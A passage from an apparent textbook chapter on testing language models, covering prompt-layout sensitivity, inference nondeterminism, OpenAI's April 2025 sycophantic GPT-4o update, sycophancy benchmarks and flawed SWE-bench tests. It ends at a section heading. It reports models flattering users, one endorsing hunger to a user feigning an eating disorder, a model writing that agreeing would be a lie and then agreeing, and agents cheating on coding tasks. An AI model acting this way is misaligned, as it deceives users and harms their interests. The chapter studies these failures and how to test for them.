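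The results from Zhou and colleagues show how this can distort a comparison between models. The table gives their figures for prompts that asked the models to reason step by step.

| Model | Relation violated | Relation held, both answers wrong | Both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 20.8% | 18.2% | 61.0% |
| o4-mini | 22.1% | 21.7% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 24.7% | 19.6% | 55.7% |
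| Llama 3.3 | 25.4% | 22.2% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.8% | 16.4% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 29.4% | 13.9% | 56.7% |

o4-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner answered both questions correctly about equally often. But when o4-mini was wrong, it was more likely to give the same wrong answer twice, so it looks considerably more reliable than DeepSeek Reasoner if judged by violations alone.

If the relation is valid, the share of violations therefore sets only a lower limit on the share of wrong outputs in the test. Each violation proves that at least one of two outputs is wrong, so a violation rate of 20% means that at least 10% of the outputs were wrong. A test run without violations is equally hard to interpret. If 300 randomly chosen real inputs all pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.0% with an oracle that recognises every error, but 3.7% with one that recognises only 27% of them. Testers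 without correct answers would not know that percentage. The bound also does not apply to the altered inputs, which may be quite unlike those the system receives in use.

Terragni recommends a more modest use, in which developers write five to ten relations for their own system, run them whenever the model or prompt changes, and watch for a rise in violations. False alarms matter less here because many recur from version to version. A rise is a good reason to investigate, but a fall could mean that the new version makes either fewer mistakes or more consistent ones. Developers would still need some questions with known answers to tell which.

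## Prompt formatting in language models: same question, different score

Testers can get very different scores for the same language model, even when they have the correct answer to every question. The score depends partly on how they lay out the prompt, the text the model receives, and partly on how they mark the reply. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only features such as separators, spacing and capitalisation, and one model's accuracy on the same questions varied by as much as 76 percentage points. Later research traced much of this variation to rigid marking. But when people marked a sample of replies by their meaning, the model's answers to 27% of the questions were still right with some prompts and wrong with others.

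### Changing the layout and nothing else

The experiment covered 53 tasks in which the model chose from a short list of answers. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or five solved examples and a new case. For every task, the researchers varied only the layout, keeping the wording and examples fixed. They might put a colon or a dash after "Passage", separate two fields with a line break or a semicolon, write the labels in capitals, or number the options I and II instead of A and B. They used a set of rules to exclude layouts that nobody would plausibly type.

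Sclar and colleagues were in effect running a metamorphic test, in which changing the layout should not change the accuracy. *Software Testing of Generative AI Systems* (Aleti, 2023) describes testing models this way with prompts reworded to keep the same meaning. Sclar and colleagues also had the correct answers, so they could measure accuracy as well as consistency.

"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" reports the gap between the best and worst accuracy across ten random prompt layouts per task. The median gap was 7.5 points. The largest, 76 points, came from Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 layouts per task, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. These figures depend on the number of layouts tested, because adding a layout can widen the gap but never narrow it.

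One of the largest differences arose in a task of sorting passages by whether the stereotype they concern is about gender, profession, race or religion. The two layouts differ only in whether a colon or a space follows the words "passage" and "answer". The researchers scored them in two ways. Ranking checks whether the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the other permitted answers. Matching checks whether the model's written reply begins with the correct answer.

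| Layout | Accuracy by ranking | Accuracy by matching |
|---|---|---|
| "passage:" and "answer:" | 4.3% | 61.2% |
| "passage" and "answer" | 82.6% | 33.2% |

Removing the colons raises accuracy by 78 points under ranking and lowers it by 28 under matching. A model that writes the correct answer 61% of the time can evidently do the task to some extent, so the score of 4.3% must come largely from the ranking method. But scores under matching also depend on the layout. This pair of layouts is an extreme case. A single small change of layout moved accuracy by five points or more 11% of the time under ranking and 24% under matching.

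The researchers also looked for a pattern that would let testers predict these effects. They changed one feature of a layout, then another, and measured the accuracy of all three versions. If accuracy responded smoothly, it would usually rise both times or fall both times. It did so in about 33% of cases, the rate expected if the order were random, since two of the six possible orders of three numbers steadily rise or fall. The accuracy of two layouts is therefore little help in guessing the accuracy of one between them.

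Layout also affected which model looked better. When LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other model would lead by at least two points with a different layout. In about three-quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a tester who used either layout alone would have had strong statistical support for the wrong general conclusion.

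### Marking replies by their meaning

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity came from how replies were scored. One common rule counts the words a reply shares with the expected answer. If the expected answer is "50 years", a model that replies "50 years" to one prompt and "Fifty years" to another gets only half marks for the second reply, even though both are correct.

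Ranking the option letters by probability can also misidentify a model's answer when the prompt asks for a full sentence. One prompt in the study asked for a reply in the form "I have chosen option B". A model that is about to write "I" gives little probability to any of the letters at that point, so the highest-ranked letter may not be the one it would eventually have chosen.

The researchers tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates for each set. The templates varied both the wording of the instructions and the layout, so the test was broader in that respect than the one from 2023. The researchers scored the replies by the customary rule where one existed. They also gave each question, its correct answer and the model's reply to another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether the reply matched the answer.

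For Gemma 2, a small Google model, accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% under ranking, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates. Under the judge, the average was 90% and the standard deviation only 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge. With 12 templates, so wide a range would require a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so the two figures cannot both be right. A check with a different judge also produced a standard deviation of 0.5.)

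The table also shows rank agreement, which is the average correlation between the model rankings from each pair of templates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the last column, three students marked one model's replies to 50 questions from each set.

| Question set | Rank agreement, customary rule | Rank agreement, judge | Questions with the same verdict for all 12 templates |
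|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA (facts) | no rule | 0.81 | 88% |

On MATH, the usual rule already did as well as the judge because it accepted different ways of writing the same expression. The other rules therefore fell short because they rejected too many correct replies, and a better rule could sometimes replace the judge. On GPQA Diamond, rank agreement reached only 0.50 even with the judge. Part of the reason may be that the four small models compared had similar scores, so a few changed answers could reorder them.

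Hua and colleagues took the last column as evidence that templates hardly matter. Overall, the students gave the same verdict for all 12 templates on 73% of the questions. On the other 27%, the model was right with at least one template and wrong with at least one other. Average accuracy can hide such changes. If a new template turns 15 right answers into wrong ones and 15 wrong answers into right ones, the score stays the same, although 30 users would notice a difference.

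The 27% figure may also be less serious than it sounds, because each question had 12 chances to produce an odd result. If each reply had an independent 2.6% chance of differing from the model's usual verdict, about 27% of questions would have at least one such reply. In practice, the changes probably cluster in questions that are hard for the model, as the low figure for GPQA Diamond suggests.

Hua and colleagues did not repeat the 2023 experiment, in which Sclar and colleagues found the largest gaps in models trained to continue text. They tested models trained further to follow instructions. But these included an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose standard deviation fell from 14.1 points under the customary rule to 1.8 under the judge. Much of the apparent improvement must therefore come from better marking, not just better models. The newest model in the study was GPT-4.1-mini, from April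 2025, so the results do not establish how stable the much stronger models of 2026 are.

### New names, new numbers and an irrelevant remark

Besides changing a question's layout, testers can change its content in ways that should not make it harder. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic questions, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 new sets of 100 problems. The correct answer changes with the numbers, but a computer can calculate it because the steps stay the same.

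"GSM-Symbolic" also describes a test in which each problem included a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | New names and numbers, with irrelevant remark |
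|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers affected the models more than changing the names. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst scores on the 50 new sets were more than 12 points apart. If the model had answered all versions of each problem equally well, every set would have had the same score, so some answers must have gone from right to wrong when only the names and numbers changed. The size of the gap adds little to this evidence, because the scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, and the highest and lowest of 50 random draws typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations, or 13 points, apart.

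In 2025, Desi Ivanova and colleagues raised a statistical objection to the drop in scores from the original problems to the new ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested whether the 50 new scores differed on average from the original score, treating the original score as exact. But that score comes from only 100 answers, so it also depends on chance. Ivanova's group proposed a test that allows for chance in both the original and new scores. In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues disagree with some of that test's assumptions but concede that, under them, their results would not be statistically significant.

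A rough alternative is to treat the original problems as a 51st set. Phi-3-mini's original score is then 1.5 standard deviations above its average on the new sets, which could easily be chance. Gemma 2 9B's is 2.6 above, which is harder to explain by chance. Most of the 25 models did better on the originals, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they all answered the same 100 problems, and nearly all would benefit if the original numbers happened to be slightly easier. The new problems had more three-digit answers, although the researchers found that two of the models could do such sums almost perfectly. Models may also have seen the originals during training, a risk Aleti describes for any published set of test questions.

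None of this explains why the irrelevant remark lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points and Gemma 2 9B's by 57. Giving Llama 3 8B eight solved versions of the same problem, without the remark, did not restore its accuracy. However, some of the remarks may have made the question ambiguous. In one problem, the solver must work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but o1-mini and o1-preview left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might also assume that the donation is relevant. Giving the same problems to schoolchildren would help separate the models' mistakes from flaws in the questions.

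The researchers also lengthened some problems with clauses that did matter, such as a discount on large phone bills. Adding two such clauses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 88.0%, while o1-preview's stayed about the same. These clauses make the problem harder, so a drop in accuracy here is not instability.

Later models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, still answered inconsistently in the logic test by Zhou, Li and colleagues. That test included no irrelevant remarks, so it does not show whether these models would still subtract the small kiwis.

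### The same prompt and a different reply

Even an identical prompt can produce different replies. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible token, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those scores. Testers can turn off this randomness so that the software always picks the token with the highest score, but the replies can still vary.

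The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains that the order of additions varies in practice because the number of requests the server handles together varies. Many people had assumed the cause was that the parts of a processor finish their work at unpredictable times. But when the company ran the same large calculation 1,000 times on one processor, the results were identical to the last digit.

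A server groups requests from different users into batches, which grow when the server is busy. Each processor core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among the cores and combine the results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the token scores, usually by too little to matter. But if two tokens have almost the same score, the change can put the other one ahead, and the model then continues from a different text. Other users' traffic can therefore decide which token comes next, much as a rule's place in the file decided which of two equally ranked rules fired in the backpack program.

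Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with randomness switched off. It received 80 different replies, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. The next words gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 replies and "New York City" in the other eight. Those eight can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so the 992 must have diverged from one another later.

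Both birthplaces are correct, and a judge that marked replies by meaning would accept either. The effect on accuracy can be more serious when a model reasons at length before answering. According to the abstract of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences in early tokens can lead a reasoning model into a different chain of thought and change its accuracy. Changing the number or type of processors can have the same effect as changing the batch size.

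Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another program for running language models adopted the approach.

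This also affects how to interpret tests that vary the prompt. Hua and colleagues switched the randomness off, but they do not report how often a verdict changed when they sent the same prompt again. Rounding alone may therefore have caused the mixed verdicts on some of the 27% of questions that had them. Running each question 12 times with the same template would have shown how many.

### What each remedy removes and leaves

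Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of scores over many layouts, which makes it harder for a developer to mistake a lucky layout for a better model. To reduce the computation needed, they wrote a program that runs most of its trials on the layouts that look best or worst so far. For a task with 2,500 questions and 320 layouts, it estimated the gap between the best and worst layouts to within two points using 5% of the 800,000 trials in a full comparison. *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of sensitivity to prompts, observes that the documents announcing widely used models often contained no analysis of this sensitivity.

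Reporting a range of scores does not make the model less sensitive to layout, and the range does not reflect how often people use each layout. If 95% of users choose a layout on which the model scores 90% and the rest choose one on which it scores 40%, the average user gets 87.5%, but the reported range is 40% to 90%. A company whose own software writes every prompt can choose one layout and test only that, which Sclar and colleagues consider reasonable, but it cannot control how customers word the text they add to the prompt. Asking the model to choose the best wording may not help either, since *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can write variations of a prompt but cannot identify which will work best.

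Developers can try to reduce the sensitivity itself by training models on varied prompts. They already do this to some extent, because the collections they use to teach models to follow instructions contain many templates. The evidence that it works is mixed. In 2023, Falcon-7B-Instruct still had large gaps in score despite such training. The newer models that Hua and colleagues tested were stable on average, but so was the older Llama 2 under the same judge, so varied training may not be the reason. Training on one kind of variation may also fail to help with another. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 arithmetic problems with one added clause, it did slightly better on other problems of that kind and worse on problems with two added clauses.

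Grading by meaning stops correct replies from being marked wrong because of their form, but the tester then has to trust the judge. In the check with different judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini marked the replies and 2.0 points when Gemini did, so at least some of that variation came from the marking. The judge also needs a correct answer to compare with, and many of the tasks people give language models have none.

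For some uses, scoring should require an exact format. Suppose a hospital's software reads a model's reply and accepts only a number followed by "mg". If the model writes "fifty milligrams", a grader that checks only meaning would pass the reply, but the software would reject it. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the buyer needs, so testers have to establish that before they can decide how much of a model's sensitivity to prompts is real.

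Reproducible inference makes the same prompt always give the same reply, so a developer can repeat a failure while looking for its cause. If the model, software and processors stay the same, any change in the reply after the developer edits the prompt must come from the edit. But removing a colon can still change the reply, and a wrong answer will be wrong every time. Reproducibility can also hide how close a decision was. The eight replies that began differently on an ordinary server revealed a near-tie, but 1,000 identical replies provide no more evidence than one. Testers who repeat trials of an agent to find out how often it fails would therefore need to restore some randomness or vary the task to learn anything from the repetitions.

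## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: release tests that missed flattery

Unlike the tests of prompt layout, most conversations with a chatbot have no correct answer to compare a reply with, so developers also measure whether users like the replies. OpenAI relied partly on that measure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version scored well in tests, and users in a small trial preferred it. But none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their own interests. The new version was so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started.

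### Four days in April

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

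By Sunday, OpenAI had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't see, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The March version that OpenAI restored also flattered users too much, though less than the April update. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates, which included the March version, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

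### How a thumbs-up can reward agreement

In the last stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, among other things. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In a longer account in May, it added that the update had changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

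In an invented example, someone asks about a plan to spend their savings on a café. The main signal scores a frank reply 3 points above a flattering one. The thumbs-up signal adds 2 points to the flattering reply, and another change adds 2 more. With either change alone, the frank reply still leads by 1 point, but with both, the flattering reply leads by 1 and training makes flattery more likely. Tests of the separate changes would not reveal the problem, and tests of the combined model would reveal it only if they measured flattery.

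Users also give a thumbs-up too early to judge the advice. They rate how a reply feels when they read it, and may not learn for months that the café was a bad idea. Some of what people recognise as sycophancy is also pleasant. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), ratings of chatbot conversations separated into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Raters associated obsequiousness with negative qualities but excitement with positive ones.

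However, the general preference for agreement seems to be weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets of people's choices between chatbot replies. In the dataset with the strongest effect, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, with the rest tied. In the dataset with the weakest effect, it was more agreeable in 15.8% and less agreeable in 14.3%, again with the rest tied.

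They conclude that the preference occurs mainly where agreement is often appropriate, such as when the user has a fact right. One collection, Chatbot Arena, fits this conclusion poorly. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that an automated grader rated invalid, voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points. In the Community Alignment collection, which sampled people in five countries to study differences in values, participants slightly favoured the less agreeable reply in the same comparison, by 2.3 points. The behaviour that wins approval therefore depends on whom the developer asks and how. None of these collections contains ChatGPT's thumbs-up data, so they cannot show how strong the bias was in April.

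### What each release check measured

OpenAI's May account describes four kinds of check.

| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Whether the model seemed helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's stated values | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
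| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Trial on a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, choices between paired replies, and usage | Users seemed to like it |

Most of the offline evaluations could not have detected the flattery, because a model can score well in mathematics and still praise every user excessively. The safety tests mostly covered deliberate misuse, but flattery harms users who have no bad intentions. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but mostly to track progress rather than to block a release.

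The user trial was the most misleading check because it used the same kind of evidence as the training. If flattery earns thumbs-up, training on thumbs-up produces more flattery, and the trial then shows an improvement. A larger trial would only have measured this apparent improvement more precisely. Unlike Digital, which had not asked the people who assembled its computers what they needed from R1, OpenAI did consult its users, but it recorded what they liked and not whether the advice was good for them.

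Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 100,000 typical users would include about 70 such people. Even if the new version had been dangerous for all 70, the average rating would barely have changed, and some of them might have rated it highly.

The spot checks came closest to finding the fault. A few experts had the impression that something was wrong, but no existing measure could confirm it. OpenAI had to weigh that impression against favourable figures from real users, and it launched the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a commercial reason for the launch. The share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, and four employees said that users in the trial were more likely to return daily with the new version.

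The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Both can be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. If the employees are right, OpenAI had already identified the problem and lacked only a rule requiring someone to act on it.

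### Giving testers' unease more weight

OpenAI announced such a rule in May. It committed to formally treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds to block a release, even when the evidence was indirect measurements or qualitative judgements and the user trial looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests to the release process, give spot checks more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. Updates would come with notes on their known limitations, because OpenAI had expected the April update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance.

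The rule on qualitative judgements addresses the decision that went wrong in April. But OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object or who can overrule them, and the commercial pressure remained. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less, and some found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year.

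Volunteers can describe what bothers them, which users can't do with a thumbs-down. But volunteers may be unusually enthusiastic about the product, so OpenAI would need to treat their approval as cautiously as the trial's results.

### From a written aim to test cases

OpenAI also promised better tests of whether its models follow its Model Spec, a public document that describes how it wants them to behave. The version that OpenAI (2025) published on 11 April, two weeks before the update, already had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", but OpenAI had not turned this requirement into a release test.

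Some flattery is easy to test for. The facts in a reply to an objective question "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". This is a metamorphic relation, so a tester can ask whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy, ask again with "I'm sure it's fine" or "I've heard it's dangerous" added, and compare the facts in the three replies.

For subjective questions, OpenAI asks in the document for constructive feedback and behaviour like that of "a firm sounding board". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. Both sample replies praise it warmly, but one fails because it does not mention that the poem departs from the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. A tester can check for that remark, though a poet who broke the pattern on purpose might find it unhelpful.

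Another example is harder to interpret. A user asks about a definition of the US electoral college and adds that it seems "kind of bad". OpenAI labels one sample reply sycophantic because it calls the definition great and says it needs no changes, although this contradicts the user's stated opinion. A reply that agrees with the user also fails, but for not being constructive. The labels make sense if the user wrote the definition and is hoping for reassurance, but the user never says so. A grader that checked only for agreement with the stated opinion would label the agreeing reply sycophantic instead.

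Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe how OpenAI turned the whole Model Spec into tests. They divided it into 225 clauses and wrote 596 short conversations, each with a rubric defining compliance. In one, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. Under the rubric, only a single haiku complies. GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, scores each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median is 6 or 7. To check the rubrics, people labelled invented replies as compliant or not, and these labels were compared with the results of applying the rubrics.

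GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, so its score deserves some caution. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they don't reflect how common or important each situation is. The tests include fewer than three conversations per clause, which is too few to show much about any single requirement. Guo and Wolfe write that the document should in theory be enough for the grader, but that rubrics made its verdicts more accurate. So someone still has to interpret the wording case by case.

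Outsiders can do the same with a published document. *SpecEval* (2025) tests a clause on rational optimism with a student who keeps failing and wants a message that guarantees success through hope alone, with no practical steps. One reply assured the student that success was bound to come. The student had asked for that assurance, so the case also raises the question of whether the clause or the user's request takes priority. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Alan Chan argues that developers should publish how they ensure adherence and how closely their models adhere.

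### Measurements of later models

For GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on a fixed set of messages, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early trials of the fast model with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less for paying users. OpenAI did not give the scoring rules or the underlying rates, so it is unclear how often users still encountered sycophancy.

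*GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the reduction but warns that training against a bad behaviour may eventually teach a model to hide it better. A lower score is weak evidence that this hasn't happened if the same kind of score guided the training. Tests by other people, using other definitions, are more informative.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a mistaken user who would not give up. The simulated user argued with each model for up to 25 turns and adapted each objection to the model's last reply. In 100 conversations it held a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. In another 100 it took a stereotype for granted. A model counted as collapsed once it asserted the user's claim as a general truth. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the model had collapsed after 5 and 25 turns.

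| Model | False belief, 5 turns | False belief, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

In 2% to 8% of conversations, the model did not give the correct position even at the start, and the figures for false beliefs include these conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own, and its verdicts matched a person's on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

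Few real users argue through 25 messages, so these rates don't represent everyday use, but they show that a short test can be badly misleading. After five turns, GPT-5.6 Terra had a perfect record on stereotypes and Claude Sonnet 5 did not, but after 25 turns the two models were almost equal. The adaptive user also caused far more collapses than scripted objections did, so a fixed set of messages like OpenAI's may understate the problem.

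Where the researchers could read the reasoning a model writes before replying, it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the collapses they analysed, so ignorance does not explain most of these failures. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro described agreement as a lie in its reasoning, then agreed anyway in its reply. A quiz on the same facts would not have revealed this problem.

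Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which includes endorsing a false claim but not a true one. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase. The 14-model test makes a broad increase more plausible, although its profiles described invented people.

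### Tests that disagree

SycEval, a benchmark by Fanous and colleagues, defines sycophancy more broadly. According to *PARROT* (2025), SycEval counts any change under pressure from a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse. It found an overall rate of about 58%, mostly from changes to the right answer. A model that accepts a valid correction would therefore look more sycophantic on SycEval, but not by the definition of Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

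SycEval also led to a dispute about the effect of an objection's timing. In its mathematics questions, models gave way in 61.75% of cases when the user objected before the model had answered, and in 56.52% when the user objected afterwards. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that the milder objections differed in content as well as timing. The early ones named an answer, while the late ones only asked whether the model was sure.

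They tested small open models and added a late objection that did name an answer. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 14 to 49 points. Some increase is expected, since a model told only that it is wrong has to guess which answer the user prefers. When both early and late objections named an answer, the early ones had less effect in three of five comparisons, the opposite of SycEval's finding. Moving the instruction about reply format from the objection to the question also raised one model's rate of giving way by 19.0 points and lowered another's by 7.8. Measurements of sycophancy, like those of accuracy, are thus sensitive to prompt wording.

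Even tests within one benchmark may be only weakly related. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) explains Syco-bench's tests, which measure, among other things, how far a model's position follows the user's, whether the model favours an idea because it is the user's own, and whether the model accepts delusional statements. *PARROT* reports correlations below 0.3 between these tests. A developer that adopted only one of them could release a model that does badly on the others.

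### An ordinary mistake or an impossible specification

Willison (2025), a software developer, compared OpenAI's May account to a good post-mortem of a service outage, except that it described a personality bug. Much of the evidence supports treating the episode as an ordinary failure of release management. OpenAI had a written requirement and had discussed the risk for some time. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Testers felt that something was wrong, and users found the fault almost immediately. OpenAI could probably have detected the problem by showing the model 100 deliberately terrible business plans and counting how many it praised.

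The studies of 2026 support the general claim that nobody can fully specify in advance how a chatbot should treat people. Researchers define sycophancy differently, OpenAI's own examples need interpretation, and users disagree about how warm a chatbot should be, much as MYCIN's evaluators disagreed about which drugs to prescribe. But this disagreement doesn't explain why OpenAI missed the April fault, because praising hunger to someone with signs of an eating disorder is wrong under any of these definitions.

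Under Rushby's minimum competency requirement, a developer can require that a model never change a fact to match the user's opinion and never encourage self-starvation, without specifying how warm it should be. Such a list will be incomplete, and OpenAI concedes that its evaluations won't catch everything. Gradual release offers some protection against the failures they miss. OpenAI took two days to go from a small trial to all of ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. If it had paused at a few per cent of users and read their complaints, it might have found the flattery while far fewer people were receiving it.

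## Coding benchmarks and agent trials: when the success test is wrong

Coding benchmarks can misjudge success, even though checking whether a repaired program works seems easier than judging a chatbot's manner. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers have widely used to compare language models, tests repairs by running the repaired programs. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it had examined from the set were flawed. One of its models had failed each of the 138 at least some of the time. Results can also depend on how cheating is scored. One estimate of the longest task a model can handle is 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 if it counts as success. Even when the test is sound, agents that pass it once often fail it on another attempt.

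### How hidden tests judge a repair

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the benchmark's scoring. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code from before the fix, which it then edits. The benchmark then runs two groups of hidden tests. Tests in the first group fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second group pass both before and after a correct fix, so they catch edits that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

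The people who originally fixed the fault wrote the tests to check their own repair, so the tests can reject a different repair that works just as well. In an invented example, an online shop's function `read_price` crashes when it receives "1,200". According to the fault report, it should return 1200. The original programmer wrote a new function, `strip_commas`, and made `read_price` call it. The test file loads both functions and then checks the price. A model instead adds one line to `read_price` that deletes the commas, and the function then returns 1200. But the model's version has no `strip_commas`, so the test file stops with an error before it checks any price, and the model scores the same as if it had done nothing.

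OpenAI found this fault in a problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. In a problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed the tests.

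### What OpenAI's two audits covered

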